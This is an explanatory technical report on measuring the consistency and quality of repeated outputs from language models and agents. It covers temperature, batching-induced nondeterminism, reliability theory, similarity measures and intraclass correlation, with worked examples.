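# Measuring consistency and quality in repeated outputs from generative AI

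## Why one instruction gives different outputs, and what to ask of them

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other material in response to an instruction, and most give a different output when someone repeats the instruction. A chatbot may omit a clause from a contract summary after including it an hour earlier, and a coding assistant may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system needs to measure both consistency, which is how far the repeated outputs agree with one another, and quality, which is how correct or useful each output is. Consistency can't stand in for quality, because a system that keeps giving the same answer is sometimes right but may also be repeating a mistake.

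In this report, an item is one question, task or instruction in a test, worded identically every time. A run is one independent attempt at an item, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. Papers also call this a trial, a rollout or a sample. When a grader can mark each output right or wrong, accuracy is the share of all runs, across all items, that are right.

### Where the variation comes from

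A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This random draw is deliberate and is called sampling. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

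A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take just two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the better one has a 73% chance. At 2 that falls to 62%, and at 0.5 it rises to 88%. As the temperature approaches zero the chance approaches 100%, and at zero itself (where the formula would divide by zero) the software simply takes the highest-scoring token each time.

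Small chances of variation add up over a long output. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of picking its most likely token at every step. Over 200 tokens, a fairly long paragraph, the chance of picking the most likely token every time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Most departures are harmless, such as "but" instead of "however". But every later token depends on the ones before it, so an early departure can change the content of the rest of the output.

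A researcher who plans to remove sampling by setting the temperature to zero should first check that the model allows it, because many recent models do not. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes in its documentation that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, along with top_p and top_k, two settings that restrict sampling to the more likely tokens. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, contains a user's table in which OpenAI's reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) generally take no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature if its reasoning effort is "none". These are second-hand accounts of particular models, and providers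 change such rules often.

Even where it does, outputs can still differ because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1230, get 1234, and round it back to 1230. Adding another 4 would again leave 1230. If it added the two 4s first and then added 8 to 1230, it would get 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, gives a more extreme case in which eight numbers that should sum to zero produced 102 different totals when a program shuffled them 10,000 times. A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions for each token.

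Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the order changes from one run to the next because the many processors in a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The same large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave identical results, and the calculation a model performs to produce a token normally involves no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first.

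The better explanation is batching. A server groups the requests that have arrived and runs them through the model together, because the chips work more efficiently that way. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request may therefore have its numbers added in a different order when it is batched with three others than when it is batched with three hundred. The user cannot see or control the other requests. Usually this does not affect the output, because the top token leads by far more than a rounding error. When two tokens nearly tie, though, a rounding error can change which one ranks first.

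Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by giving the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference doesn't lower the quality. When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

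This is good evidence about the cause, because changing the suspected cause removed the whole effect, but it comes from one model and one prompt. The broader claim is that changing server load is the main reason nearly all commercial services vary at temperature zero. That claim rests on an argument about how such servers work, and outsiders cannot test it by swapping the kernels of a closed service. The fix also slows the software down. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the same work and describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program that people use to run open models on their own machines.

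*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that the number and version of graphics chips can change a model's output, as batch size can. It reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

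A provider may also replace the model behind a name without announcing it. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, ranks these silent updates as the greatest threat to reproducibility at temperature zero. Sampling scatters runs around a stable pattern, but an update can move the pattern itself, so that runs agree with each other before the update and after it, but the two sets differ. On chat websites, features such as memory and custom instructions can add text to the model's input, so the model may receive different input even when the user types the same words. Lin also warns that some research software stores a reply and returns it when the same request is repeated, which would make any system look perfectly consistent.

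An agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, may use tools to search the web, read a live page or query a database. Its outputs may also differ because a page changed between two runs. Whether that counts as inconsistency in the system depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing an agent to watch prices cares about the whole setup, including the web pages. A researcher who wants to isolate the model would save copies of the pages and use them in every run.

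### Two older pairs of terms

Both the choice of what to hold fixed and the distinction between consistency and quality are old in measurement. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), draws that distinction for laboratories. It defines precision as the closeness of agreement between independent results under stated conditions, and notes that precision "does not relate to the true value". Trueness is the closeness of the results' long-run average to the true value, and bias is the difference between that average and the true value.

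Suppose several people ask a system to estimate the calories in a meal that has 600. Outputs of 748, 750 and 752 are precise but have a bias of 150. Outputs of 450, 590 and 760 average exactly 600, so they show no bias, but that average doesn't help someone who receives only one of them. ISO uses "accuracy" to mean trueness and precision combined, which is broader than the share of right answers.

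The same standard names two extremes for the stated conditions. Under repeatability conditions, the procedure, operator, equipment and place stay the same and little time passes between tests. Under reproducibility conditions, the laboratories, operators and equipment differ. Sending an item to one dated version of a model five times in an afternoon, with the same settings, comes close to repeatability. Sending it through several hosting companies, each with its own chips and software, is closer to reproducibility, and the outputs should vary more.

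The analogy is limited because ISO restricts the standard to results on a continuous scale, where averaging can cancel errors above and below the truth. Named answers, such as Lisbon in one run and Madrid in another, cannot be averaged.

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational tests, distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. Validity concerns whether evidence and theory support the interpretation of the scores for a given use. It covers more than the quality of an output, because the test itself can be at fault. A test with a wrong answer key, for example, would mark the same correct outputs wrong on every run.

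The investigator decides what counts as a replication. Lee and Harris say that no definition is universally correct and that the choice should depend on how the scores will be used. They define a "true score" as the average score over replications, which need not reflect what the test was meant to capture. If a model answers an item wrongly on every run, its true score and every observed score on that item are zero, so there is no measurement error. On their account, bias can lower validity but does not affect reliability. If variation in bias does enter a reliability coefficient, it counts as part of the variation in true scores and raises the coefficient. Consistent errors therefore don't lower reliability, and a person who reads "reliable" in its everyday sense will be misled.

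Consistency here means agreement between runs of the same item. Test-retest reliability is a narrower term for the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items and not from repetition. It therefore depends on how much the items differ as well as on how steady the runs are.

### Four cases

Consistency and quality are separate properties, so the outputs for a single item can fall into four broad cases. For example, an instruction might ask for the amount due on an invoice for $1,200 of goods with a 5% discount, where the right answer is $1,140.

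| Case | Amounts given in five runs |
|---|---|
| Steady and right | $1,140, $1,140, $1,140, $1,140, $1,140 |
| Steady and wrong | $1,200, $1,200, $1,200, $1,200, $1,200 |
| Variable and mostly right | $1,140, $1,140, $1,200, $1,140, $1,140 |
| Variable and mostly wrong | $1,200, $1,260, $1,140, $1,195, $1,200 |

The steady and wrong system ignores the discount every time. This error is hard to catch in practice, because a user who gets suspicious and asks again receives the same figure and may well take it as confirmation. With the variable systems, asking again at least shows that the answers vary. Those systems differ in how often they are right, and someone who asks only once cannot tell which of the four systems they are using.

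The table has no row for "variable and always right" because, when only one figure is correct, a system that is right on every run gives the same figure every time. Outputs can vary and all be good when a task has many good answers. For example, a system could write five excellent poems that are quite different from each other.

### Repeating and rewording

All of this concerns repeating the same instruction; changing the wording is a separate experiment. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a guide from the testing organisation ETS, describes reliability as consistency across testing occasions, editions of the test, or raters. A repeated run corresponds to a new occasion, and a reworded instruction to a new edition. Psychologists call editions built to measure the same thing parallel forms.

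Lin applies this distinction to language models and adds stability across settings and model versions, which has no counterpart in classical testing. In one study Lin cites, a change as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)" shifted models' moral judgements. A model might do that and still give the same output every time under each label. The special kernels described above would guarantee identical outputs for an identical prompt at temperature zero, but not for a prompt in which a comma has moved. Results from repeated runs therefore apply only to the exact wording tested.

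### Three systems, five items, five runs

Suppose a team runs three systems five times on each of the same five items, which gives 25 outputs per system. In the tables, 1 means the output is right and 0 means it is wrong.

System A gets items 1 to 3 right every time. On items 4 and 5 it gives the same wrong answer every time.

| System A | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
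| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Items right | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 15 of 25 |

System B gets every item right in three runs out of five.

| System B | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
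| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Items right | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 15 of 25 |

System C gives one wrong answer to each item and repeats it in every run.

| System C | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Runs right |
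|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Items right | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 25 |

System C has an accuracy of zero. Systems A and B both have an accuracy of 60%, and listing the accuracy of each run would not distinguish them, because every run of either system gets three of the five items right.

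## When two outputs count as the same

In the tables above, System A gives the same wrong answer to item 4 in all five runs. That claim depends on what makes two answers the same. Three runs might read "The answer is B.", "B" and "It's B, since the discount applies". A program that compares text finds three different outputs, while one that extracts the letter finds the same answer three times. Both results are correct, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret unless the tester also states the level of comparison.

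| Level | Two outputs match if | A pair that matches here but not on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Text | every character is the same | (top row) |
| Answer | a program extracts the same choice, number or name | "The answer is B." / "B is correct." |
| Meaning | a reader would take them to mean the same | "Paracetamol" / "Acetaminophen" (two names for one drug) |
| Consequence | the user would do the same thing next | "Exclude: no control group." / "Exclude: wrong age group." |
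| Actions | an agent takes the same steps in the same order | the same four checks, then "fix the record" / "quarantine the record" |

Identical text always contains an identical answer, but a match at one of the other levels doesn't guarantee a match at the rest. Two outputs can both choose B for contradictory reasons, so they share an answer but differ in meaning. An automatic essay marker can write much the same comments twice but award 69 once and 70 once, which changes the student's result if the pass mark is 70. Two runs of a customer-service agent can both issue a refund when only one of them checked who the customer was.

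The tester also has to choose how to summarise the matches. Suppose ten runs of an item give B nine times and C once. Total agreement, which requires every run to match, is 0. The share of runs with the most common answer is 0.9. Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of runs that match, is 36 out of 45, or 0.8. Total agreement also tends to fall as the tester adds runs. If each run independently has a 95% chance of giving B, all ten runs will give B about 60% of the time, but all thirty runs will give B only about 21% of the time.

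The choice of consistency measure can matter a lot. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly answered 16 questions about two research papers. The reported stability was 92.3% (443 of 480 responses), but only 11 of the 16 questions (69%) got an identical response in every run.

### Identical text and identical answers

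An early measurement covered both of the top two levels, though its models are now old. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave eight multiple-choice tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B, ten times each. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which ought to have made the outputs identical. They then worked out total agreement separately for the raw text and for the extracted answer. These are the figures for two models on four of the tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

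| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo: same text | Same answer | Median accuracy | GPT-4o: same text | Same answer | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spotting a joke name | 5.6% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 76.6% | 91.1% | 50.9% | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

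In college mathematics, GPT-4o did not write the same text all ten times for any question, and its answer also changed on half of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more consistent but far less accurate. Output length may partly explain the difference in consistency, because longer outputs generally had lower agreement in the study, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 76% text agreement suggests that it wrote very little.

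Accuracy also varied, with a gap of 5 to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs on some tasks. On college mathematics, Mixtral answered 75% of questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 3% correctly in all ten. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation. However, when they ran the smaller Llama on their own chips without the usual speed-ups, the outputs were repeatable, which fits the batching explanation.

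In a later study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept some randomness, and their results suggest that larger models give much steadier answers. They asked open models each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) was consistent on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 50% at 1.0. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was consistent on 98% and 94%.

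Over the same change in temperature, the small model's accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. At each temperature, its accuracy across the ten repetitions had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. At the highest temperature, half of the questions failed the consistency test, but someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model was very steady. System B is a smaller example of the same problem.

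Raw text varies more between runs than the extracted answer does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and an 8-billion-parameter Llama in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Requiring identical text is useful for checking whether software is repeatable, but it's too strict for most other purposes.

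### When the matching is at fault

When a program extracts and compares answers, its mistakes can look like inconsistency in the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, wording the instructions in 12 different ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options instead of reading its written answer. Under this scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model judged whether the written answers matched the key.

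Some of the variation was real, because when people checked a sample of the answers, the verdict still changed for 27% of the questions under at least one of the 12 wordings. A good rule-based matcher can also grade answers adequately. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results close to the model grader's.

This experiment tested rewording, but the same fault can affect exact repeats. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) describes an automatic scorer that rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". If a model alternated between the two spellings, that scorer would mark one right and the other wrong.

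Software can create false agreement too. In the older records that *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed, a defect could insert a default decision, without recording that it had done so, whenever the program failed to read the agent's decision. Several unreadable outputs would then have looked like a unanimous verdict. A tester should count unreadable outputs separately.

### Similar wording and similar meaning

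Longer answers often have no letter or number to extract, so researchers score how similar they are. In *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.1 a set of 17 questions about congenital muscular torticollis, a neck condition in babies, and repeated them three days later. The average similarity between the two runs was 0.75 by word overlap and 0.92 by embeddings.

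The word-overlap measure, TF-IDF, counts the words in each answer and gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. The training aims to give texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions, even if they share few words. For either kind of list, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them,

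cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have a length of 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

The gap between 0.75 and 0.92 looks like good news, with the wording changing and the meaning staying put. A single "not" shows why that conclusion is too quick. Take these two answers to a patient:

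- You should take ibuprofen with this medicine.
- You should not take ibuprofen with this medicine.

Two outputs can share seven of their eight distinct words, with a cosine of 0.94 between their plain word counts, and still differ in meaning. Embeddings often do no better at telling such outputs apart. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase scored 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97, and no model scored the paraphrase higher than the negation.

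That is only one sentence, and embeddings do detect negation to some extent. In a larger set of pairs that people had rated as close to equivalent, Cao found that the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time. An error rate of nearly a quarter is still far too high for checking whether two pieces of medical advice agree. Training embedding models on medical text may not fix the problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) chose a medical embedding model as the best available and still cautioned that embeddings may score "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" as highly similar.

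So a similarity score of 0.92 is weak evidence that the caregivers would have received the same advice twice. Kim and colleagues had ten clinicians grade only the answers from the first run, and the clinicians found that several left out important cautions. If the second run had included a missing caution, the score would probably have barely changed.

Embedding scores from different studies are also hard to compare because they may use different scales. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports average similarities of 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini, based on asking each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each. These averages were calculated after rescaling each cosine *S* to (*S* + 1) / 2. The original cosines average 0.864 and 0.936. On the rescaled measure, two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0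 would score 0.5.

Raw cosine similarities between answers to the same question are rarely near zero, because the answers share a topic. One family of embedding models in Cao's tests gave scores of 0.6 or more to pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar. A study can also report the similarity between answers to *different* questions, to show how much of the score comes from subject and style alone.

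Word overlap is a crude measure, but it can make a change in outputs easier to see than embedding similarity does. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, ran the same questions through GPT-4o three times and compared the results with answers from July 2024. The new runs had embedding similarities of about 0.97 with each other and 0.93 to 0.95 with the old answers. One measure of shared words fell much further, from 0.71 to 0.55. The researchers attributed the change to minor updates to the model.

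### How well the measures match people's judgement

If the goal is to measure consistency of meaning, a sensible standard is whether people think two answers mean the same thing. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three small open models answer 100 prompts ten times each. Half of the prompts were questions about short stories, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers recruited 2,976 people to rate the similarity of pairs of answers on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

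It then compared these ratings with automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Compares | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | shared words and phrases | 0.74 |
| ROUGE | shared words and phrases | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | embeddings of individual tokens | 0.71 |
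| Universal Sentence Encoder | embeddings of whole texts | 0.75 |

Embeddings did hardly any better than counting shared words. All four measures did worse on the real conversations, where the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues got slightly better results when they scored each answer by its mean similarity to the other nine, with the best of these measures reaching 0.80.

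These correlations are good enough for ranking prompts from steady to variable. They don't validate any particular score, because Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores. A measure that scored every pair between 0.90 and 0.99 could still rank them well. The answers were also short, averaging about 53 tokens, and the raters were members of the public, who might see two medical answers as nearly identical when they differ in a dose that a pharmacist might find alarming.

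Another approach is to count two answers as the same if each implies the other. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings, groups answers this way. Two answers that differ only by a "not" should then fall into different groups, provided that the model checking for implication detects the difference.

### The same practical consequence

Often the simplest solution is to ignore the wording of two outputs and compare the outcomes they lead to. This works well when the system sorts things into a few categories. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review, then repeated the whole procedure. The decisions matched on 1,037 records (91.7%).

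Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262. Comparing only these totals would overstate repeatability, because the first run kept 14 records that the second missed, and the second kept 15 that the first missed. A research team that ran the procedure once would therefore have lost a different set of studies depending on which run it got.

Whether two outputs count as the same depends on what the user needs them for. For a review team, "Exclude: no control group" and "Exclude: wrong age group" are the same decision, unless the team has to publish its reasons for exclusion. A tester therefore has to define the categories before looking at the outputs, or they will be tempted to group together outputs that disagree.

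### The same sequence of actions

An agent's final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it, and the route can matter for cost, auditing and side effects such as sent emails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for comparing routes, one for how often the agent uses each type of action and one for the order of those actions.

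The measure of frequency uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of action *i* in two runs, and *m*ᵢ is the average of those two shares, then

*D* = ½ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ).

The measure of action shares is 0 when the two runs have identical shares and 1 when they have no action in common. The measure of order is the edit distance between the two sequences (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) divided by the length of the longer one. Subtracting either result from 1 gives a consistency score, which the tester averages over all pairs of runs.

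Suppose an agent handles the same refund request three times:

| Run | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | look up order, read policy, look up order, refund |
| 2 | look up order, look up order, read policy, refund |
| 3 | look up order, read policy, email customer, refund |

Runs 1 and 2 use the same actions equally often, so *D* is 0 and the frequency score is 1. Turning one into the other takes two edits out of four, so the order score is 0.5. For runs 1 and 3, *D* is 0.16, which gives a frequency score of 0.84, and they differ by a single substitution, which gives an order score of 0.75. Run 1 is therefore closer to run 2 by frequency but closer to run 3 by order. Neither formula weights differences by importance, although an unexpected email to a customer may matter much more than a lookup done in a different order.

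Rabanser and colleagues found that agents scored substantially higher on frequency than on order, partly because of how the scores are calculated. Any change in how often an agent uses an action, or in the order of its actions, requires edits and so lowers the order score, but a change of order alone doesn't affect the frequencies. The frequency score can therefore never be lower than the order score, so the size of the gap is more interesting than its direction.

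Both measures compare only the type of action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also compared the details that agents passed to their tools, such as dates and search terms, in 19 tasks with six models and ten runs each. The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for the details. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

Khatchadourian compared the same runs of newer models at several levels. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented financial cases three times, and the score was the share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

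| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, details and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Requiring the details to match as well as the tool names can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the drop between the last two rows is expected, but its size is surprising. With three runs, the most common result always covers at least one of them, so the lowest possible score is 33%, and a score of 45% is close to that minimum.

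How much the definition of a match matters varies from case to case. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. There was a real difference in the evidence, however, because two runs found a summary of 50 earlier cases when they searched for past fixes, while the third used a different search term and found nothing. The three runs also worded their reasons differently when they passed the case to a human, and exact matching counted that as a difference too.

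All of these comparisons depend on complete records. In a separate test, Khatchadourian took 48 runs that had agreed perfectly and deleted every recorded action. The agreement score stayed at 100% because the empty records all matched.

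## Test-retest coefficients applied to model outputs

Studies of repeated model outputs often borrow test-retest coefficients from psychology and medicine. These coefficients depend on how much the items vary in difficulty as well as on how well the runs agree, so a system can score low because its runs disagree or because the items are all about equally hard for it.

### True scores and errors

Most of these coefficients come from classical test theory, which treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* (the average over repetitions) and an error *E*:

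*X* = *T* + *E*.

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances of the two add up, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

Researchers cannot observe true scores, but they can estimate a test's reliability by giving it to the same people twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally variable, the two sets of results share only the true scores, and the correlation between the sets equals the reliability.

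A school exam is meant to distinguish strong pupils from weak ones. When a tester runs one AI system repeatedly, the items take the place of the pupils and the runs take the place of the sittings. For right-or-wrong scores, an item's true score is its success rate *p*, the probability that a run gets it right. Its error variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the system always or never gets the item right and highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. Classical test theory usually assumes that error variance is the same for every pupil, but here it differs between items, so a single coefficient averages over steady items and erratic ones.

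Changing the test-taker from a person to a model also changes what the coefficient is useful for. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, a study of magnetic brain stimulation, describes reliability as how well a measure can distinguish subjects despite measurement error. Doctors need this to identify which patient has the abnormal reading. Someone choosing a chatbot usually cares about the error variance itself, and rarely about how well one run separates the chatbot's easy questions from its hard ones.

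Some studies replace the usual test subjects with something else, such as AI models. *Business Arena* (2026) had AI agents run a business in a simulated marketplace, ten times per model, and compared the final net worths. Its coefficient of 0.626 measures how well the results distinguish the models from one another, so adding a very weak model would raise it.

### The one-way ICC from mean squares

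The usual estimate of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. If *B* is the between-item variance and *W* is the within-item variance, then

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

Neither variance is directly visible in the data. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive both from two quantities called mean squares. Suppose a tester runs *n* items *k* times each. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the score of item *i* in run *j*, *x̄*ᵢ the average for that item, and *x̄* the average of everything. Then

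MSW = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ᵢ)² / (*n*(*k* − 1)),

MSB = *k* Σᵢ (*x̄*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1).

The within-item mean square, MSW, estimates *W*. The between-item mean square, MSB, needs a correction, because item averages differ for two reasons. Some items really are harder, and each average also contains leftover noise, with a variance of *W*/*k*, because it comes from only *k* runs. The item averages therefore have an expected variance of *B* + *W*/*k*. MSB is *k* times their variance, so it estimates *kB* + *W*. Subtracting MSW and dividing by *k* leaves *B*, and substituting both estimates into the definition gives

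ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*k* − 1) MSW).

This is the one-way ICC, which groups the scores only by item. For System A, the item averages are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 0.6 add up to 1.2, so MSB is 5 × 1.2 / 4, or 1.5. For System B, every item average is 0.6, so all the variation is within items.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
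| MSW | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Estimated *B* | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0 |
| ICC | 1 | −0.25 | undefined (0 / 0) |

The test-retest coefficient distinguishes System A from System B, which accuracy could not do. It cannot be calculated for System C, although C is as consistent as A.

A real variance can't be negative, but System B's estimate is −0.06 because the formula subtracts the noise that chance should have left in the item averages, and B's averages contain none. Every item has exactly three right runs. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, all five items would get exactly three right only about once in 200 attempts. A negative ICC therefore means that the items look more alike than independent runs would normally make them. In real data it usually means that any difference between items is too small to detect, and analysts commonly read it as zero. The lowest possible ICC is −1 / (*k*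 − 1), which is −0.25 for five runs.

### Choosing a form

*How much habituation is enough?*, a paper on behavioural research, lists six forms of the ICC and gives three questions for choosing among them: whether the analysis should group scores by occasion as well as by item, whether a difference in average score between occasions matters, and whether the unit is a single measurement or an average of several.

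Grouping by occasion as well gives a two-way analysis, which splits MSW's variation into a mean square for the runs, MSC, and one for what remains, MSE. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the two resulting forms, written here with MSB for the items:

ICC(C,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (*k* − 1) MSE),

ICC(A,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (*k* − 1) MSE + *k*(MSC − MSE) / *n*).

The C stands for consistency, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this report, because this form ignores a constant shift between runs. The A stands for absolute agreement, which counts the shift as disagreement. Suppose a system marks three essays at 60, 70 and 80, and a second run gives them 70, 80 and 90. The consistency form is 1 because the gaps between the essays are unchanged, while the absolute-agreement form is 0.67 and the one-way form is 0.60. If the pass mark is 65, the shift changes the first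 essay's result from a fail to a pass.

Such a shift is common with human examiners because one is often stricter than another. Runs of a model are normally interchangeable, so the one-way form usually fits unless something changes between rounds, such as a silent model update. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three forms. If they nearly agree, there is no sign of a shift and the one-way form will do. If the consistency form is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement form, there is a shift, and the researcher should report both two-way forms. This check is quick and useful when rounds are days apart, but it would miss an update that raised scores on some items and lowered them equally on others.

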